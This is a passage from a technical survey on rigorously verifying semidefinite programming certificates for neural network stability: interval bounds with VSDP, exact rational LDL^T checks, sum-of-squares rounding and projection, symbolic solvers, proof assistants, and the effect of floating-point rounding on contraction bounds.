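2. Choose $m$ entries of $X$ that the $m$ equations determine uniquely once the other entries are fixed, and fix the others at their computed values.
3. Solve for the chosen entries with a verified method for linear systems. The result is an interval for each entry, and together these intervals contain an exact solution.
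4. Prove that every symmetric matrix within the intervals is positive semidefinite. If this fails, increase $\varepsilon$ and start again.

The largest possible value of $\mathrm{tr}(CX)$ over the intervals is then a proved upper bound on $p^*$.

The one-neuron network with $w = 0.9$ illustrates the method. Its dual problem maximises $Z_{22}$ subject to $Z_{11} = 1$, $Z_{22} = 0.9Z_{12}$ and $Z \succeq 0$. At the optimum, $Z_{12} = 0.9$ and $Z$ is singular. With $Z_{12}$ fixed at 0.89 instead, interval arithmetic gives a tiny interval around 0.801 for $Z_{22}$. Every matrix in this enclosure is positive definite, because $0.801 > 0.89^2 = 0.7921$. Since the dual is a maximisation problem, the exact solution in the enclosure gives a lower bound on the optimal value, so no contraction certificate of this kind can have $r^2 < 0.801$, or a rate better than about 0.895.

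Solving the linear system takes the most computation. In the contraction LMI for 50 neurons, $P$ and $L$ have 1,325 independent entries, and the equality form has about as many equations. Safety claims rarely need this step, because a single exact solution of an LMI proves that the gain is no larger than a given number. The bound from the equality form is useful only for checking whether a better certificate might exist.

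### Results on benchmark problems

Jansson and colleagues implemented both bounds in the verification software VSDP and tested it with SDPT3 on the 85 problems from SDPLIB. VSDP found a finite lower bound for all 85. For the problems with a finite condition number, the median guaranteed accuracy was $4.9\times10^{-7}$, where accuracy is the difference between the two bounds divided by the larger of 1 and the average of their absolute values.

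The lower bound took a median of 0.045 times the solver's running time to compute, and the upper bound took 2.4 times. For thetaG51, one of the largest problems, another solver took about an hour, the lower bound 45 seconds and the upper bound almost two hours.

The bounds were much looser for the problems control1 to control11, with accuracies between $1.2\times10^{-4}$ and $5.9\times10^{-2}$. For control11, VSDP proved only that the optimal value lies between −31.96 and −30.12. Later tests suggest that the solver's answers were largely the cause. Jansson reports results for four solvers in the manual for the 2012 version. The times are medians, relative to the solver's running time.

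| Solver | Median accuracy | Accuracy on control11 | Time for lower bound | Time for upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPT3 | $1.7\times10^{-8}$ | $1.1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.01 | 2.04 |
| SeDuMi | $4.6\times10^{-7}$ | $6.8\times10^{-3}$ | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| SDPA | $5.4\times10^{-8}$ | $2.4\times10^{-5}$ | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| CSDP | $1.0\times10^{-8}$ | $4.2\times10^{-4}$ | 1.55 | 1.00 |

With SDPT3, the guaranteed accuracy for control11 was about 500 times better than in the earlier test. For control10, however, VSDP found no finite upper bound with SDPT3 but reached an accuracy of $1.7\times10^{-6}$ with CSDP. It is therefore worth trying a second solver before concluding that a problem is too difficult.

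The times for the lower bound differ because SDPT3 and SDPA tend to return a $y$ that satisfies the LMI with a margin, so VSDP's first test usually succeeds. CSDP and SeDuMi tend to return an interior $X$ instead, so VSDP often has to solve again to get a lower bound. SDPT3 and SDPA therefore suit users whose certificate is an LMI better.

The way a user writes the problem can also prevent a verifier from finding a finite bound. Some solvers accept only non-negative variables, so users write an unrestricted variable as the difference of two non-negative ones. Both parts can then grow together without changing the difference, which makes the problem ill-posed. For an antenna-design problem with two unrestricted variables, VSDP found no finite lower bound after the split. Without the split, the lower and upper bounds agreed to about eight digits. The same problem can arise in sum-of-squares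 programs, because the coefficients of an unknown Lyapunov function are unrestricted.

The current version is VSDP 2020. Its manual and the latest update listed in its repository both date from January 2022. VSDP runs in MATLAB or GNU Octave, requires INTLAB, and works with eight solvers, including MOSEK but not Clarabel or SCS. Users of other solvers can program the lower bound themselves in a few lines. The Institute for Reliable Computing in Hamburg, which develops VSDP, reports rigorous solutions for problems with up to 20 million variables.

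### Proving that a problem is infeasible

A solver's report that no solution exists is also only approximate and can be wrong. SDPT3 falsely reported infeasibility for the three-by-three problem. It also returned its infeasibility code for the benchmark problem thetaG11, for which VSDP then proved upper and lower bounds on the optimal value that agree to within $4.2\times10^{-7}$.

To prove that the equality form has no solution, one needs a vector $y$ with

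$$-\sum_i y_iA_i \succeq 0 \quad\text{and}\quad b^\top y > 0.$$

If a feasible $X$ existed, $b^\top y$ would equal $\mathrm{tr}\big(\sum_i y_iA_iX\big)$, which is at most zero, contradicting $b^\top y > 0$. The conditions on $y$ are all inequalities, so interval arithmetic and an eigenvalue test are enough to check them.

In an example from Jansson's manual, a two-by-two matrix $X \succeq 0$ must satisfy $X_{11} = -0.01$ and $2X_{12} + 0.1X_{22} = 1$. The first equation cannot hold, since $X \succeq 0$ requires $X_{11} \ge 0$. The simplest proof of infeasibility, $y = (-1, 0)$, gives the singular matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, which an eigenvalue test with rounding may fail to confirm as positive semidefinite. SDPT3 returned $y \approx (-100.008,\ -0.00008)$, which gives a positive definite matrix, and VSDP verified the proof.

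VSDP could not prove infeasibility in a three-by-three example with another negative diagonal entry, where every valid $y$ gives a singular matrix. It did certify all four infeasible problems in SDPLIB.

Proving that an LMI has no solution is harder, because the proof is a matrix $X \succeq 0$ with $\mathrm{tr}(CX) < 0$ that must satisfy $\mathrm{tr}(A_iX) = 0$ exactly for all $i$. VSDP encloses a solution of these equations in intervals, as it does for the upper bound, and then tests every matrix in the enclosure.

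### Infeasible does not mean unstable

Even a verified proof of infeasibility says only that no certificate of the chosen form exists. Consider the ReLU network

$$x^+ = \max(-1.5x,\ 0).$$

A positive state moves to 0 in one step. A negative state becomes positive and then moves to 0. Every trajectory therefore reaches the origin within two steps and never gets farther from it than 1.5 times its initial distance, so the origin is globally asymptotically stable.

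Yet the contraction LMI has no solution at $r = 1$. With $w = -1.5$, the matrix that must be positive semidefinite is

$$-M = \begin{pmatrix} P & 1.5L \\ 1.5L & 2L-P \end{pmatrix}.$$

Take the positive definite matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -6 \\ -6 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then

$$\mathrm{tr}(-MZ) = 6P - 18L + 9(2L-P) = -3P,$$

which is negative for every $P > 0$, whatever the value of $L$. If $-M$ were positive semidefinite, this trace could not be negative. The proof is exact, since it involves only whole numbers and the fraction 1.5.

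The LMI omits the bias, so a certificate would have to hold for every bias, and none does. With a bias of 1, the network becomes $x^+ = \max(1-1.5x,\ 0)$, and a state that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The infeasibility proof rules out a certificate that covers both networks, but it does not show that the original network is unstable. Proving instability would require evidence about that network itself, such as a trajectory that provably fails to converge.

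## Rounding to rational numbers and checking exactly

Arithmetic with fractions does not round, so an exact test can determine the sign of a number however close it is to zero. But the numerators and denominators gain digits as the computation proceeds.

### Inequalities without equations

A contraction certificate has no equality constraints that rounding could violate, and the stored weights are already fractions with power-of-two denominators, so they need no rounding. The user rounds the solver's $P$ and $L$ to short fractions, computes $-M$ from them exactly and tests whether it is positive semidefinite. If the solver's values make $-M$ positive definite, a fine enough rounding keeps it positive definite.

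The exact check uses the $LDL^\top$ factorisation (whose $L$ is unrelated to the multipliers) because Cholesky factorisation requires square roots, and the square root of a fraction is usually irrational. The factorisation is $A = NDN^\top$, where $N$ is lower triangular with ones on the diagonal and $D$ is diagonal. The algorithm takes the first diagonal entry as its pivot, subtracts multiples of the first row from the rows below to clear the first column, and repeats this on the smaller matrix that remains. The pivots are the diagonal entries of $D$, and $A$ is positive definite exactly when they are all positive.

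In *On the Generation of Positivstellensatz Witnesses in Degenerate Cases*, Monniaux and Corbineau add a rule for singular matrices. The algorithm skips a zero pivot if the rest of its row is also zero. A negative pivot, or a zero pivot in a non-zero row, proves that $A$ is not positive semidefinite.

Take the two-neuron network with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its largest singular value is about 1.21, so $P = L = I$ certifies no rate below 1. Suppose that for $r = 7/8$ a solver returns a $P$ with diagonal entries 1.0007 and 3.9962 and off-diagonal entry 0.0004, and multipliers 0.9991 and 4.0105. Rounding to whole numbers gives $P = L = \mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$ and

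$$-M = \begin{pmatrix} 49/64 & 0 & -1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 49/16 & -1 & -2 \\ -1/2 & -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pivots are $49/64$, $49/16$, $17/49$ and $1220/833$. All are positive, so the network contracts at rate 7/8.

The exact test also works on the boundary of the cone. For the single neuron with $w = 0.9$, $P = L = 1$ and the claimed rate $r = 0.9$, Rump's test failed because $-M$ is singular. The computer stores $r$ and $w$ as the same fraction, so the exact pivots are $r^2$ and $1 - w^2/r^2 = 0$, which proves the claim.

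### How long the fractions get

Multiply $-M$ by a common denominator, so that its entries are whole numbers of at most $b$ bits. Each pivot is then a ratio of determinants of upper left blocks. By Hadamard's bound, a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of its rows, and a row of $n$ such entries has length at most $\sqrt n\,2^b$. The determinants therefore have at most about

$$n\big(b + \tfrac12\log_2 n\big)$$

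bits. For $n = 100$ and $b = 53$, this is about 5,600 bits, or 1,700 decimal digits.

A laptop should factorise such a matrix in about a second. For a network of 1,000 neurons, $-M$ has order 2,000, the bound is about 117,000 bits, and the exact factorisation would probably take a day or more.

Shorter entries reduce the work. Rounding $P$ and $L$ to multiples of $2^{-10}$ keeps their common denominator with the weights small, whereas unrelated denominators such as 3, 7 and 11 multiply together. Weights of very different sizes also lengthen the entries, because the common denominator must be large enough to represent the smallest weight. If the certificate has a margin, the user can round $-M$ to 16 bits and subtract a bound on the rounding error from its diagonal. For a matrix of order 100, the determinants then have at most about 1,900 bits.

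Checking the signs of the characteristic polynomial's coefficients is another exact test, and it is sometimes faster than elimination. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when these coefficients alternate in sign, with zeros allowed. Peyrl and Parrilo found this test much slower than $LDL^\top$ in *Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients* (2008). Monniaux and Corbineau found it faster, using software that computes the polynomial modulo many primes and then reconstructs the exact coefficients. A similar test based on the minimal polynomial was even faster.

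The LMI contains the squared gain $\gamma$, while the claim concerns the gain $\sqrt\gamma$. The user can avoid computing a square root by choosing a fraction $g$ first and putting $\gamma = g^2$ into the LMI. If a certificate for some $\gamma$ already exists, any positive fraction $g$ with $g^2 \ge \gamma$ is a valid bound on the gain. For example, 1.4143 is a valid bound when $\gamma = 2$, since $1.4143^2 = 2.00024449$.

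### Round, project, test

A sum-of-squares certificate also has to satisfy equations. The Gram matrix $G$ must reproduce every coefficient of the polynomial $p$, and rounding its entries generally destroys this property. Peyrl and Parrilo restore it as follows:

1. Solve the SDP numerically without an objective, so that $G$ lies well inside the cone.
2. Round $G$ to a matrix $\tilde G$ of fractions.
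3. Compute the exact error in each coefficient of $\beta^\top\tilde G\beta$. If $k$ entries of the matrix contribute to a coefficient with error $e$, subtract $e/k$ from each of them.
4. Test the result with $LDL^\top$.

Step 3 computes the orthogonal projection $\Pi(\tilde G)$ of $\tilde G$ onto the affine space $\mathcal L$ of symmetric matrices that reproduce $p$. This is the matrix in $\mathcal L$ closest to $\tilde G$. Roux's floating-point test proves that a similar corrected matrix exists but does not compute it.

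Let $\|\cdot\|_F$ be the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Suppose that $G \succeq mI$, that $G$ lies at distance $\delta$ from $\mathcal L$, and that $\|G-\tilde G\|_F \le \tau$. Then the method succeeds if

$$\tau^2 + \delta^2 \le m^2.$$

To prove this, note that $G - \Pi(G)$ is perpendicular to $\mathcal L$, while $\Pi(\tilde G) - \Pi(G)$ runs along it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

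$$\|\Pi(\tilde G)-G\|_F^2 = \|G-\Pi(G)\|_F^2 + \|\Pi(\tilde G)-\Pi(G)\|_F^2 \le \delta^2+\tau^2,$$

because projecting two points never increases the distance between them. Replacing $G$ by $\Pi(\tilde G)$ therefore moves each eigenvalue by at most $\sqrt{\delta^2+\tau^2} \le m$, and none becomes negative.

If $\delta < m$, a fine enough rounding always works. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Peyrl and Parrilo often succeeded with much coarser roundings, even on some problems without a strictly feasible solution.

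### A small example

Peyrl and Parrilo use the polynomial

$$p = 2x_1^4 + 2x_1^3x_2 - x_1^2x_2^2 + 5x_2^4.$$

With $\beta = (x_1^2,\ x_1x_2,\ x_2^2)$, a Gram matrix must satisfy $G_{11} = 2$, $G_{12} = 1$, $2G_{13}+G_{22} = -1$, $G_{23} = 0$ and $G_{33} = 5$. Suppose a solver returns

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0003 & 0.9998 & -1.9604 \\ 0.9998 & 2.9211 & 0.0002 \\ -1.9604 & 0.0002 & 4.9997 \end{pmatrix}.$$

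Its margin is $m \approx 0.67$ and its distance from $\mathcal L$ is $\delta \approx 0.0006$. Rounding to one decimal place changes it by $\tau \approx 0.06$, so the condition holds easily.

After rounding, $G_{13} = -2$ and $G_{22} = 2.9$, and the coefficient of $x_1^2x_2^2$ is $-1.1$ instead of $-1$. Three entries contribute to it, namely $G_{13}$, $G_{31}$ and $G_{22}$, so each increases by $1/30$. The other coefficients are already right. The projected matrix is

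$$\Pi(\tilde G) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -59/30 \\ 1 & 44/15 & 0 \\ -59/30 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and elimination gives the pivots $2$, $73/30$ and $43834/16425$. The factorisation also supplies the squares:

$$p = 2\Big(x_1^2+\tfrac12x_1x_2-\tfrac{59}{60}x_2^2\Big)^2 + \tfrac{73}{30}\Big(x_1x_2+\tfrac{59}{146}x_2^2\Big)^2 + \tfrac{43834}{16425}\,x_2^4.$$

Anyone can check this identity by multiplying it out. Rounding to whole numbers would have given a shorter proof, because $G_{13} = -2$ and $G_{22} = 3$ satisfy the equation.

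One can also remove the equations before calling the solver. Here, every Gram matrix has $G_{13} = -y$ and $G_{22} = 2y-1$ for some number $y$, so the solver only has to find $y$. Any fraction near its answer reproduces $p$ exactly, so $\delta$ is zero. For polynomials of high degree, however, the version with equations is usually more efficient.

### Other ways to correct the error

The projection also works for general linear equations $Az = b$. After rounding $z$ to $\tilde z$, one adds the smallest correction that removes the residual,

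$$A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}(b-A\tilde z),$$

computed in fractions. *Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube* (2026) uses this method to certify the polynomial $x_1x_2\cdots x_8 + 11/1000$ in a counterexample to a conjecture of De Klerk and Laurent. Its final test computes all principal minors, the determinants of the blocks with matching rows and columns. There are $2^s-1$ of these for a matrix of order $s$, so this test suits only small matrices.

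Magron and Safey El Din (2021), in *On Exact Reznick, Hilbert-Artin and Putinar's Representations*, avoid the exact factorisation. Before calling the solver, they subtract a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the squares of all monomials in $\beta$ from $p$. They then factorise the numerical Gram matrix approximately, round the resulting squares and compute exactly what is left over. The reserved squares absorb the leftover terms. For example, if the product of two monomials $a$ and $b$ has a leftover coefficient $u$, then

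$$\varepsilon(a^2+b^2)+u\,ab = \tfrac{|u|}{2}(a\pm b)^2 + \Big(\varepsilon-\tfrac{|u|}{2}\Big)(a^2+b^2),$$

where the sign is that of $u$. The right side is a sum of squares if $|u| \le 2\varepsilon$. For degree $d$ and $n$ variables, their upper bound on the length of the fractions grows like $(4d+2)^{4n+3}$, compared with $(4d+2)^{6n+3}$ for rounding and projection. Whether either bound is tight is unknown.

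In local stability proofs for neural controllers, $V$ and its level set come from two separate SDPs. For an exact proof, the user should round $V$ before solving the second SDP, so that both certificates concern the same function. The activations also need exact polynomial descriptions. ReLU has one, as do the functions that Detailleur and colleagues designed to imitate softplus and tanh, but tanh itself does not.

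### Solvers with more digits

In double precision, a solver may return a matrix that is farther from $\mathcal L$ than from the boundary of the cone, so that $\delta \ge m$. A high-precision solver reduces $\delta$. Near a solution, each interior-point iteration typically gains a roughly constant number of digits, so computing 40 digits takes a few times as many iterations as computing eight. But each operation is much slower, because processors lack hardware for arithmetic on such long numbers.

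These solvers are common in discrete geometry, where the SDPs are badly conditioned and the high-precision solver SDPA-GMP regularly takes weeks to run. *Solving clustered low-rank semidefinite programs arising from polynomial optimization* (Leijenhorst and de Laat, 2024) presents a solver that exploits low-rank constraint matrices. It was 28 times faster than SDPA-GMP on the most extensive earlier computation for the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal balls can touch a central one.

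Extra digits reduce $\delta$ and allow a smaller $\tau$, but they cannot create a margin for a problem that has no strictly feasible solution.

### Guessing the null space

For a degenerate problem, one must first find the vectors $v$ with $Gv = 0$ for every solution $G$. Monniaux objected that this can be as hard as solving the problem exactly, but later developed a method with Corbineau that guesses these vectors from the numerical solution and checks the final result exactly.

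The method uses the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which finds short vectors among the integer combinations of given vectors. For each row $g_i$ of the solver's matrix $G$, Monniaux and Corbineau form a vector consisting of the $i$-th unit vector followed by $\alpha g_i$ rounded to integers, where $\alpha$ is large. Combining these vectors with integer coefficients $w$ gives approximately $(w,\ \alpha Gw)$. This is short only if $w$ has small entries and $Gw$ is almost zero, which makes $w$ a plausible exact null vector.

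The polynomial $(x^2-1)^2$, which failed the floating-point tests, shows how this works. A solver with errors of $10^{-8}$ returns a matrix close to

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\alpha = 10^8$, the coefficients $w = (1,0,0)$ give a vector with entries around $10^8$, while $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,0)$ give vectors with entries of a few units. The matrix above is the only one that satisfies the coefficient equations and $Gv = 0$ for the two vectors with small entries. Its pivots are 1, 0 and 0, and both zero pivots have zero rows, so the proof is complete.

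In larger problems, the method uses each null vector to reduce the number of unknowns and solves the smaller SDP, repeating this until it finds a strictly feasible solution. If the guessed null vectors are right, the reduction removes no solutions, because the null space of a solution in the relative interior of the feasible set is contained in the null space of every other solution. A wrong guess may make the search fail but cannot produce a false proof, since the last step is an exact check. Monniaux and Corbineau observed such failures only with search spaces of dimension 3,000 or more.

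The Motzkin polynomial is not a sum of squares, but an exact expression for it as a quotient of two sums of squares was found in 4.1 seconds. The slowest test of this kind took seven minutes. Some of the proofs run to megabytes, and one was too long for Coq to read.

Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst (2024), in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds*, made this approach much faster. They put the numerical null vectors into reduced row-echelon form, which is unique, and replace each entry by the fraction it appears to approximate. A change of basis then removes the null space from the problem. On the largest instance from *Exact semidefinite programming bounds for packing problems*, rounding took 30 seconds instead of 8 hours.

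There was also a trade-off between accuracy and proof length. The smallest possible correction gave proofs of about 11 gigabytes each. Solving for only as many unknowns as there were equations gave much shorter fractions but sometimes moved the matrix out of the cone. Adding extra unknowns, about a tenth as many as there were equations, kept the matrix in the cone and gave proofs about 500 times smaller than the smallest correction did.

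*Optimality and uniqueness of the $D_4$ root system* (2024) used this method to prove that a known arrangement of 24 balls is the only optimal kissing configuration in four dimensions. The solver computed 40 digits in 256-bit arithmetic. Rounding took under 4 hours, and the remaining checks took under 2 hours.

### Solving the LMI symbolically

SPECTRA, a library for the computer algebra system Maple, needs no numerical solution. It searches for a feasible matrix $A(x)$ of the lowest possible rank (Henrion, Naldi and Safey El Din, *SPECTRA*). For each rank $r = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, it sets up the polynomial equations $A(x)Y = 0$, where the columns of $Y$ are independent null vectors. It computes at least one real point in each connected piece of the solution set and tests exactly whether these points are feasible. At the lowest feasible rank, a connected piece that contains one feasible point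 is feasible throughout, so one of the computed points must be feasible.

The result is insensitive to how narrow the feasible set is. The LMI

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1+x_1 & x_2 & 0 \\ x_2 & 1-x_1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & x_1-c \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0$$

has the single solution $(1, 0)$ for $c = 1$. SPECTRA finds it, reports that there is no solution for $c = 1+10^{-20}$, and finds one again for $c = 1-10^{-20}$. No double-precision solver could distinguish these cases. The guarantee relies on regularity conditions, which hold for generic data but may fail for specially structured problems.

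The number of systems to solve can grow exponentially with the order of the matrix. On one family of test problems, SPECTRA took 29 seconds at order 10 and 505 seconds at order 12. A sum-of-squares problem of order 10 with 21 unknowns took 5 hours. Removing unnecessary monomials reduced its order to 4 and the time to a few seconds. The contraction LMI for five neurons already has order 10 and 20 unknowns.

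### Solutions that are not fractions

Some LMIs with rational data have only irrational solutions. For example, the two conditions

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ x & 2 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2x & 2 \\ 2 & x \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0$$

require $x^2 \le 2$ and $x \ge \sqrt2$, so $x = \sqrt2$. SPECTRA represents such a number exactly as a root of a polynomial, here $z^2-2$, together with an interval that identifies the root. Claus Scheiderer showed that the same difficulty occurs with sums of squares, by constructing polynomials with rational coefficients that are sums of squares only if the squares may have irrational coefficients.

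A strictly feasible problem always has rational solutions, because they lie arbitrarily close to any interior solution. A contraction certificate with a margin therefore never needs irrational numbers. But an optimal solution may need very complicated irrational numbers. Peyrl and Parrilo cite a result that for a generic SDP with a $20\times20$ matrix and 105 equations, the optimum is a root of a polynomial of degree about $1.67\times10^{41}$.

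Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2024), in *Certifying solutions of degenerate semidefinite programs*, start from a numerical solution and do not assume that a rational one exists. The numerical solution must be close to an exact solution $X$ of the highest possible rank. Let this rank be $r$, and reorder the rows and columns so that the first $r$ columns are independent. The other columns are then combinations of these, which means that

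$$X\begin{pmatrix} Y \\ I \end{pmatrix} = 0$$

for some matrix $Y$. Together with the linear constraints on $X$, this is a system of polynomial equations. If its solutions near $X$ form a continuum, the method fixes some entries of $X$ at their numerical values until only one nearby solution remains.

The polynomial equations can replace the semidefinite condition near $X$. They force all but $r$ eigenvalues to be exactly zero, and the other $r$ stay positive because they were positive at $X$. Kolmogorov and colleagues prove that if the numerical solution is close enough, the equations have an isolated real solution that is positive semidefinite. A computer algebra program can then find this solution exactly.

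In their worked example, a three-by-three matrix must satisfy $X_{33} = 0$ and $2X_{13}+X_{22} = 1$. Suppose the numerical solution has $X_{11} = 1$ and $X_{12} = 0$. With these entries fixed, eliminating the other unknowns leaves

$$\tfrac14(X_{22}-1)^2 + X_{22}Y_2^2 = 0.$$

Near $X_{22} = 1$, both terms are non-negative, so the only solution there is $X_{22} = 1$ and $Y_2 = 0$. Then $X_{13} = X_{23} = 0$ and $X = \mathrm{diag}(1,1,0)$. The equation also has real solutions with $X_{22} < 0$, which an exact positivity test rejects.

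Kolmogorov and colleagues tested 20 degenerate SDPs with matrices of order 2 to 6, each in its original form and after a random change of coordinates. They compared their method with the symbolic algorithm behind SPECTRA, which they ran with and without an algebraic simplification of the equations. The table shows the runs of that algorithm with simplification.

| Method | Original problems solved | Transformed problems solved |
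|---|---|---|
| Symbolic algorithm | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Numerical solution plus polynomial system | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Their method usually took a few seconds when it succeeded. It is less sensitive to the choice of coordinates, but it failed on one problem of order 4, one of order 5 and both problems of order 6. Neither method is close to handling a realistic neural network.

### Exact or floating-point

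For an LMI without equations, the main differences are as follows. The times are rough estimates for a laptop.

| | Rump's test | Exact $LDL^\top$ |
|---|---|---|
| Order 100 | about a millisecond | about a second |
| Order 2,000 | about a second | a day or more |
| Singular matrix | undecided | decided |
| What the user must trust | error analysis, rounding by the hardware, program | whole-number arithmetic, program |

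A proof assistant can check the program's work in either case, but the proofs are simpler for exact certificates because they need no theory of rounding errors. An early example was John Harrison's 2007 procedure for the proof assistant HOL Light, which searched for a sum of squares numerically and verified the rounded result inside HOL Light. It used ideas similar to those of Peyrl and Parrilo. Monniaux and Corbineau later solved 14 problems for which Harrison's system had found no proof.

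Recent work uses the proof assistant Lean. In *A Proof of the Dittert Conjecture in Dimension 4* (2026), Lean checks that the weights of the squares are non-negative and that the polynomial identity holds. *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (2026) verifies matrices with an exact $LDL^\top$ factorisation. The script that reconstructs each matrix from the certificate is unverified, but a mistake in it cannot lead to a false theorem, because Lean uses the same matrix in the final calculation and that calculation would fail. *Lean-PEP* (2026) applies exact certificates to performance bounds for optimisation algorithms, and its checker takes rational factors as input.

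The ability to decide singular cases helps only if the equality survives in the stored data. Consider the rotation

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In decimal arithmetic, $A^\top A = I$, so $P = I$ proves that distances never grow. In double precision, the stored 0.6 is slightly too small and the stored 0.8 is slightly too large, so the exact sum of their squares is about $1 + 4.4\times10^{-17}$. The exact test therefore rejects the certificate. This is correct because the stored system is unstable, although a distance takes about $3\times10^{16}$ steps to double. With the fractions 3/5 and 4/5 as data, the test accepts the certificate, but the certificate then applies to a matrix that double precision cannot represent exactly.

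## Rounding in the running network

An exact check proves that a matrix inequality holds for the stored weights, so the network contracts in real arithmetic. But a deployed network rounds after almost every operation, and the rounded map does not contract in the strict sense.

### Why computed trajectories do not meet

Consider the neuron $\max(x+1,\ 0)$ in single precision. For $x = 2^{-24}$, the sum rounds to 1. For the next larger floating-point number, $2^{-47}$ away, it rounds to $1+2^{-23}$. The exact function has slope 1, but the computed outputs differ by about 17 million times as much as the inputs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, concludes that a network's floating-point execution is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. Strictly speaking, a map between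 finitely many numbers always has some Lipschitz constant, but a constant of 17 million is too large to prove contraction.

The effect also appears in trained networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed one input value of an image by up to $10^{-6}$ and found that the classifier's outputs fluctuated irregularly, although no ReLU switched on or off.

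A recurrent network feeds such errors back into itself. For example, the network $x^+ = \max(0.95x + 0.075,\ 0)$ contracts at rate 0.95 and has its equilibrium at 1.5. Near 1.5, neighbouring single-precision numbers are $2^{-23}$ apart. If the processor evaluates $0.95x + 0.075$ in single precision with one rounding, a state stays where it is whenever the exact update would move it by less than half that distance, about $6\times10^{-8}$. Twenty neighbouring numbers satisfy this condition and are therefore fixed points. A trajectory from above stops at the highest of them, and one from below stops at the lowest. The two trajectories remain about $2.3\times10^{-6}$ apart, whereas in exact arithmetic the distance between them would tend to zero.

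### The bound that survives

Let $F$ be the exact update, which contracts at rate $r$ in the norm $\|\cdot\|_P$, and suppose that each computed step misses $F$ by at most $e$ in that norm:

$$\hat x_{k+1} = F(\hat x_k, u_k) + d_k, \qquad \|d_k\|_P \le e.$$

Let $D_k$ be the distance between the computed state $\hat x_k$ and the exact state $x_k$. Contraction and the triangle inequality give $D_{k+1} \le rD_k + e$. If both trajectories start from the same state, then

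$$D_k \le e\,(1 + r + \dots + r^{k-1}) \le \frac{e}{1-r}.$$

The computed trajectory therefore stays within $e/(1-r)$ of the exact one at all times. Two computed trajectories that receive the same inputs approach each other until they are at most $2e/(1-r)$ apart. In the example above, $e$ is $6\times10^{-8}$ and the bound is $1.2\times10^{-6}$. The outermost fixed points lie $1.1\times10^{-6}$ from the equilibrium, close to the bound.

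Rounding errors are easier to bound in the Euclidean norm than in the $P$-norm. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $P$. Converting the error to the $P$-norm and the resulting deviation back to the Euclidean norm multiplies the bound by at most $\sqrt\kappa$, so a Euclidean error of $e$ per step gives a Euclidean deviation of at most $\sqrt\kappa\,e/(1-r)$. The table shows this bound for $e = 6\times10^{-8}$.

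| Contraction rate | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 10^4$ | $\kappa = 10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95$ | $1.2\times10^{-6}$ | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ | $0.012$ |
| $1-10^{-6}$ | $0.06$ | $6$ | $600$ |

Both rates are valid contraction certificates, but a user learns little about the running network from the second if $\kappa$ is large. In a tanh network every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, so a bound of 600 is useless unless the network has many thousands of neurons. The deviation builds up over time and is at most $\sqrt\kappa\,k\,e$ after $k$ steps, so the bound is much smaller for a controller that runs for only 1,000 steps before a reset.

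For a local certificate, rounding must not carry the state out of the region where the inequality applies. If that region is the set of states within $P$-distance $\rho$ of the equilibrium, one step from any state in it ends within $P$-distance $r\rho + e$ of the equilibrium. The state therefore stays in the region if $e \le (1-r)\rho$.

### The error of a single step

A value of $6\times10^{-8}$ for $e$ suits one rounding of a number near 1. A neuron with many inputs makes many roundings. In the standard error analysis, which Murray also uses, the computed sum of $n$ products misses the exact sum by at most

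$$\gamma_n = (1+u)^n - 1 \approx nu$$

times the sum of the absolute values of the products, where $u$ is the unit roundoff. Let $|W|$ be the matrix of the absolute values of the weights. The Euclidean error in $Wx$ is then at most $\gamma_n\,\big\||W|\big\|\,\|x\|$, apart from a tiny term for underflow.

For a network of 1,000 tanh neurons with normally distributed random weights, scaled so that the largest singular value of $W$ is 0.95, the norm of $|W|$ is about 12 because the absolute values cannot cancel. The state has norm at most $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$. In single precision this gives $e \approx 0.023$ and, with $P = I$, a deviation of at most about 0.45. In double precision the deviation is at most about $8\times10^{-10}$. These are worst cases, and the actual deviation is usually far smaller because many rounding errors cancel.

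The order in which a machine adds floating-point numbers can change the result. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 if the machine adds from left to right, but 1 if it cancels the large numbers first. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic but fail to bound the output of the deployed network. They used differences caused by summation order to build networks that change their behaviour in a particular computing environment. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic does not detect this change.

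The bound $\gamma_n$ holds for every order of summation, and the argument for $e/(1-r)$ allows the errors to differ from step to step. Together they cover a parallel processor that sums in an unpredictable order, provided that $e$ is a true worst case. Faster convolution algorithms and low-precision accumulation need their own error bounds.

Convergence to the origin can survive almost intact. If the network has no bias and no input, and $\phi(0) = 0$, the error shrinks with the state. Suppose $\phi$ introduces no rounding, as with ReLU. Then

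$$\|\hat x_{k+1}\|_P \le (r+c)\,\|\hat x_k\|_P, \qquad c = \sqrt\kappa\,\gamma_n\,\big\||W|\big\|,$$

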